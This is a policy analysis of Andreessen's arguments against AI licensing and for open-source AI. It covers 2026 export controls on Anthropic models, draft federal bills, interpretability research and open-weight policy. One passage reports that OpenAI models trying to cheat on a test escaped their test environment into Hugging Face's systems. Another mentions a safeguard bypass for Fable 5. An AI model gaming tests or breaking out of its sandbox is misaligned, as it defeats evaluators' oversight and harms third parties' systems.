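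Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement through export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone. Officials had told Anthropic they were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that people could get similar results from rival models, which Commerce had not restricted. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls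 suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

This was a licence, though it covered two named models and not the whole industry. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which would make it a bootlegger, but the licence hurt the company, an incumbent that investors had recently valued at $965 billion. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military contracts. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described a related worry among critics of the White House's plans, that officials could use licensing to censor models or extract favours from companies.

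That is a good argument against leaving permission to officials' discretion, but it differs from the one Andreessen gave the senators, because here the danger came from the government's own power and did not require an incumbent to capture it. The order also reversed the China argument, since officials cited national security to restrict an American company. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told his followers that the order might drive Chinese-born researchers back to China.

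Meanwhile, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported. It would also require frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to undergo audits by federally licensed private organisations. In July the two turned the audit requirement into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers would not need a licence to release a model. However, the Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

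The bill puts most of its burden on incumbents. Its main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Licensed auditors assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill targets "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Regulators could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects startups, but it could let dangerous models escape the rules as training becomes more efficient. Large companies would also get a national standard in place of many state ones.

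Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only after persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the department but need no licence, and the companies they checked could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price.

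So Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of capture, had drafted a weaker bill than the one already before Congress. The draft contains no licence for developers, and it favours incumbents mainly by making them harder to stop. If this is capture, it is the kind Carpenter calls corrosive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a milder account. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as legislation, and that the draft left out some of what the company hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes this account in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

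None of these bills has become law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act to set a federal minimum that states may exceed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

Andreessen has been less direct about regulation than he was in 2023. Masnick complained on 29 June that he and Horowitz had gone silent about government restrictions now that Trump was imposing them, though Andreessen had posted a long satire on X earlier that month. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, described it as a mock debate in which one side complains that regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage and the other looks forward to a vast compliance industry. The satire reached no conclusion. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation that a16z published on the day of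 Masnick's complaint, discussed regulation as one of the main barriers to progress. By then Andreessen was advising Trump as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He has apparently not said publicly whether the Commerce order was the kind of licensing he had warned the senators about.

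## The defence of open-source AI and the claim that the black box was solved

Andreessen argues that the senators should keep regulation away from open-source AI because many independent reviewers make it safer, it spreads power beyond a few large companies, and it lets academics work with systems they could not afford to build. He responds to worries about misuse by saying that criminal law already covers the harm someone might do with AI, and that government and industry can use AI to defend against that harm.

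Safety is the boldest of Andreessen's reasons for defending open-source AI, because most people who wanted limits on open models in 2023 wanted them for safety. The argument also relies on a statement about the black box that one of his partners later admitted was untrue.

### Reviewing code and reviewing weights

Martin Casado reused most of the open-source passage at the eighth forum, six weeks after Andreessen's statement. He called open source "the software world's version of peer review", with thousands or even millions of people checking each line for flaws. Programmers express the same idea in the proverb "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) applies to AI.

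The proverb is roughly right about code, provided somebody is looking. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the web's traffic, because few people were reading the code. But in 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that a contributor had planted in a widely used compression tool, which he could do because the code was public.

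Weights are harder to read. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published in 2024, has eight billion of them. Reading one per second without stopping would take about 250 years and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves, because a single weight means nothing on its own. Lambert and Xu say openness lets engineers fix bugs in the software that runs a model and tune out unwanted behaviour, but neither example involves reading weights. The software is ordinary code, and tuning out behaviour takes further training.

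Repairs also work differently. When reviewers find a security flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a patch and users install it, because the flaw puts them in danger. A flaw in an open-weight model may endanger people other than its user. If reviewers discover that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the instructions will keep the old one.

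### One sentence in four documents

Andreessen addresses this difficulty in one sentence. He writes that supporters of safety guidelines often point to the "blackbox" nature of AI models, but that recent industry advances "have now solved this problem", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. If that were true, the comparison with code would be fairly sound, since reviewers could follow a model's reasoning much as they follow a program.

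Andreessen names no specific advance and cites no research. He may have been thinking of a paper that Anthropic published about three weeks before the forum. The company's researchers had separated the activity of 512 artificial neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 patterns, many of which a person could recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The result excited people in the field, but the model was far too small to be useful, and nobody had yet shown that the method worked on a large one.

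A16z kept using the claim. In November 2023 the firm sent President Biden an open letter with a reworded version, in which recent advancements "have resolved this issue". Andreessen signed the letter, along with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. On 6 December Casado gave the eighth forum Andreessen's original sentence word for word. The firm also sent the reworded version to a House of Lords committee in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, which repeats much of the Senate text with "U.K." in place of "U.S."

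Some accounts credit the Senate claim to Casado alone. One is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI. But Andreessen's statement came before both Casado's and the letter to Biden.

Researchers objected strongly. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what computations a trained model performs. He said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, he also called it "massively against the scientific consensus".

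When pressed, Casado conceded that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter he had signed, and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". During the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, Lovely reported that Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline, months after conceding the point.

None of the governments involved seems to have received a correction. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of none from a16z or the letter's signers. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Schumer's office still listed Andreessen's statement, without a note, on its page of forum statements, and Andreessen does not appear to have withdrawn the claim.

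Lovely calls the claim a lie. Carmack's explanation suggests that at least some of the letter's signatories were merely careless. Carelessness is a weaker excuse for a16z, which made the claim to two governments and did not withdraw it after a partner had admitted it was wrong.

The claim that the black box was solved probably did little harm in the Senate, where the 2024 roadmap still treated opacity as a problem. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023), the majority leader told the eighth forum that competition among open-source developers could help with safety, but only if the leading developers took a more modular approach.

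### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability has improved a great deal since 2023, but researchers in the field still don't claim to have solved the problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compared training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for growth but do not design the result.

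A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons that respond to one idea, and they call these combinations features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the 30 million could be around 3 per cent of the total.

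Researchers can also trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on each other. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to lead the model to answer "Austin". By 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. It aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

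Nanda has become less ambitious. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained why his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work that it could test on current ones. He cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more elaborate methods. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one thing, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. It can flag the request without showing how the model reasons.

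The field therefore entered 2026 with tools that can find some of a model's problems but cannot show that it has none. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, describes much of the remaining work. Its authors include Nanda, as well as Stella Biderman and Max Tegmark, who had both attended the forum with Andreessen. Biderman and Tegmark disagree about publishing weights, but neither thinks the black box has been solved.

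### What outsiders can do with public weights

Outsiders can experiment on a model even if nobody can read it. The research lab Transluce did this in 2024 with Llama 3.1-8B, which, like many models of the time, wrongly ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The researchers had already recorded which kinds of text activated each neuron most strongly, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When Llama compared the two numbers, some of the most active neurons usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

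Transluce didn't need Meta's permission because the weights were public. Yudkowsky began applauding when he saw the demonstration, because he had never before watched anyone debug a language model's thinking directly. But he noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The researchers also knew which mistake they were looking for, while an auditor checking whether a model would ever help with a cyberattack would not.

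Direct access to a model still makes audits better. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that auditors with access to a model's weights and internal activity can run stronger attacks on it and interpret it more thoroughly. A company could give auditors that access under contract without publishing anything, so their argument does not by itself justify open release.

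Biderman answers that companies would then choose their own auditors. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she told the forum that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of their models. Independent researchers who have the weights don't depend on the developer's goodwill. She also said that the safety filters on commercial models were much better at making them look safe than at making them safe.

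She wanted more than public weights. EleutherAI also publishes its training data, so writers can check whether their work is in it, and researchers can check whether a model's output is new or repeated from that data. Most companies that release weights keep the data private, partly because they fear copyright claims. Andreessen defends open-source code and models, but public weights alone aren't enough for checks like these.

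Biderman's evidence supports Andreessen's point about academia. She said that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion or more parameters, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. Google had built Minerva, a model for mathematics, but mathematicians could not use it, so EleutherAI and others began reproducing it. She proposed a clear copyright law and public money for computing power. Andreessen asks for barriers to be removed, which would not have paid for computers at EleutherAI or a university.

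The argument that open models spread power is also sound but incomplete. No supplier can withdraw or raise the price of a model that a company runs itself. But someone still has to pay to train new models, and can stop publishing them. Meta did more than any other American company to popularize open weights, but it released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

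In July 2026, a16z, NVIDIA and other companies signed an open letter that made a more careful version of the safety argument. The signatories say that many researchers can examine how open models behave, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, but they do not say that anyone can explain the models' reasoning. This version is much easier to defend. It supports letting many people test a model, but it doesn't show that their testing makes regulation unnecessary.

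### Misuse, the law and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Andreessen is right that fraud, hacking and murder are illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. But prosecution works best when the police can identify the offender, a court can reach him and the damage is limited. A hacker in a country that won't extradite him has little to fear from an American prosecutor, and punishing someone for starting an epidemic doesn't undo it. Existing law also tries to prevent harm in advance. American laboratories have to register with the government before they may hold the most dangerous pathogens, which is closer to the licensing that Andreessen opposes than to punishment after the fact.

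Delay does more harm when a model is released openly, because only the developer of a closed model can shut out criminals or switch the model off. The signatories of the 2026 letter accept Tegmark's point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and add that modified versions are hard to trace.

They answer, as Andreessen did, that open models help with defence. In July 2026 closed OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models on its own machines instead. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models that nobody else controls.

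Defence is less promising in biology, even when defenders have the same model as attackers. A software company can often patch a hole within days of finding it, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, however quickly AI designs it.

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest remained in the weights Moonshot released on 4 November.

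Removing the material before training has a big advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users with the weights can often undo refusal training cheaply. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, including Biderman, filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject. Hacking is probably harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Kimi's 81 per cent also suggests this.

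Moonshot's method also weakens the model for defenders, who test their own systems by attacking them. And it depends on the developer's goodwill, because no American law required Moonshot to use it and the next company may prefer the higher score.

### The dispute of 2026

The American government has not restricted open weights so far. In July 2024, the Biden White House saw no need for limits yet, according to O'Brien's *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (2024). The question arose again in July 2026, when Kimi K3 showed how close Chinese open-weight models had come to the best American ones. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials considered procurement restrictions and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several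 Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

The industry's open letter followed on 24 July. It asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power. Fortune (2026) reported roughly 25 initial signatories, including a16z, Microsoft and Meta. The number had reached 235 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) published *Open letters about AI development*. Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits in the name of safety, and thought the worry was reasonable after the government's action against Claude Fable 5.

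Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models but signed within days, while Anthropic did not. Axios suggested that a company's position tends to follow its business, since chipmakers gain from every additional model, while companies with closed models earn money by selling access to them.

On 4 August the administration showed leading AI companies its plan for voluntary testing before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the plan covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Xinhua (2026) added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

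The exemption gives Andreessen much of what he asked for, but it is odd as a safety measure. The government tests only closed models, even though open models are the ones that nobody can withdraw after release. The best defence of the exemption is that open models have trailed closed ones, by about four months in June 2026 according to AI Central, so the government will usually have seen similar abilities in a closed model first. This defence holds only while the gap lasts, and only if someone uses that time to fix what the tests reveal.

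Even this administration's support for open models is limited. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the White House left open models out of its list of 15 critical technologies for national security. David Sacks championed them in public while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their makers on the Entity List over the alleged copying. It was relying on narrower measures, such as procurement bans and support for American competitors.

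### Free proliferation and American dominance

Andreessen wants open-source AI to spread everywhere and the United States to dominate the technology. Whether both are possible depends on what he means by dominance.

If it means having abilities that China lacks, the two aims conflict, because a Chinese laboratory can download an American open-weight model as easily as an American startup can. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had little power to enforce the ban.

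If dominance means supplying the technology everyone else builds on, open release can help, much as giving away Android helped Google in mobile phones. a16z makes this case, arguing that whoever supplies the models can influence the norms built into them. Lambert and Xu add that American limits on open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

This only works if the most popular open models are American. a16z says that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on testing firm Artificial Analysis's capability index in December 2026. Chinese companies reached this position while Washington did not restrict open weights, so the absence of barriers was evidently not enough to keep America ahead.

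Andreessen could correctly reply that American startups still benefit from cheap Chinese models, but that supports his third point and weakens his fifth. For both points to hold, American companies would have to keep paying to train leading models and then give them away. Meta, on whose board he sits, was the American company best known for doing this.
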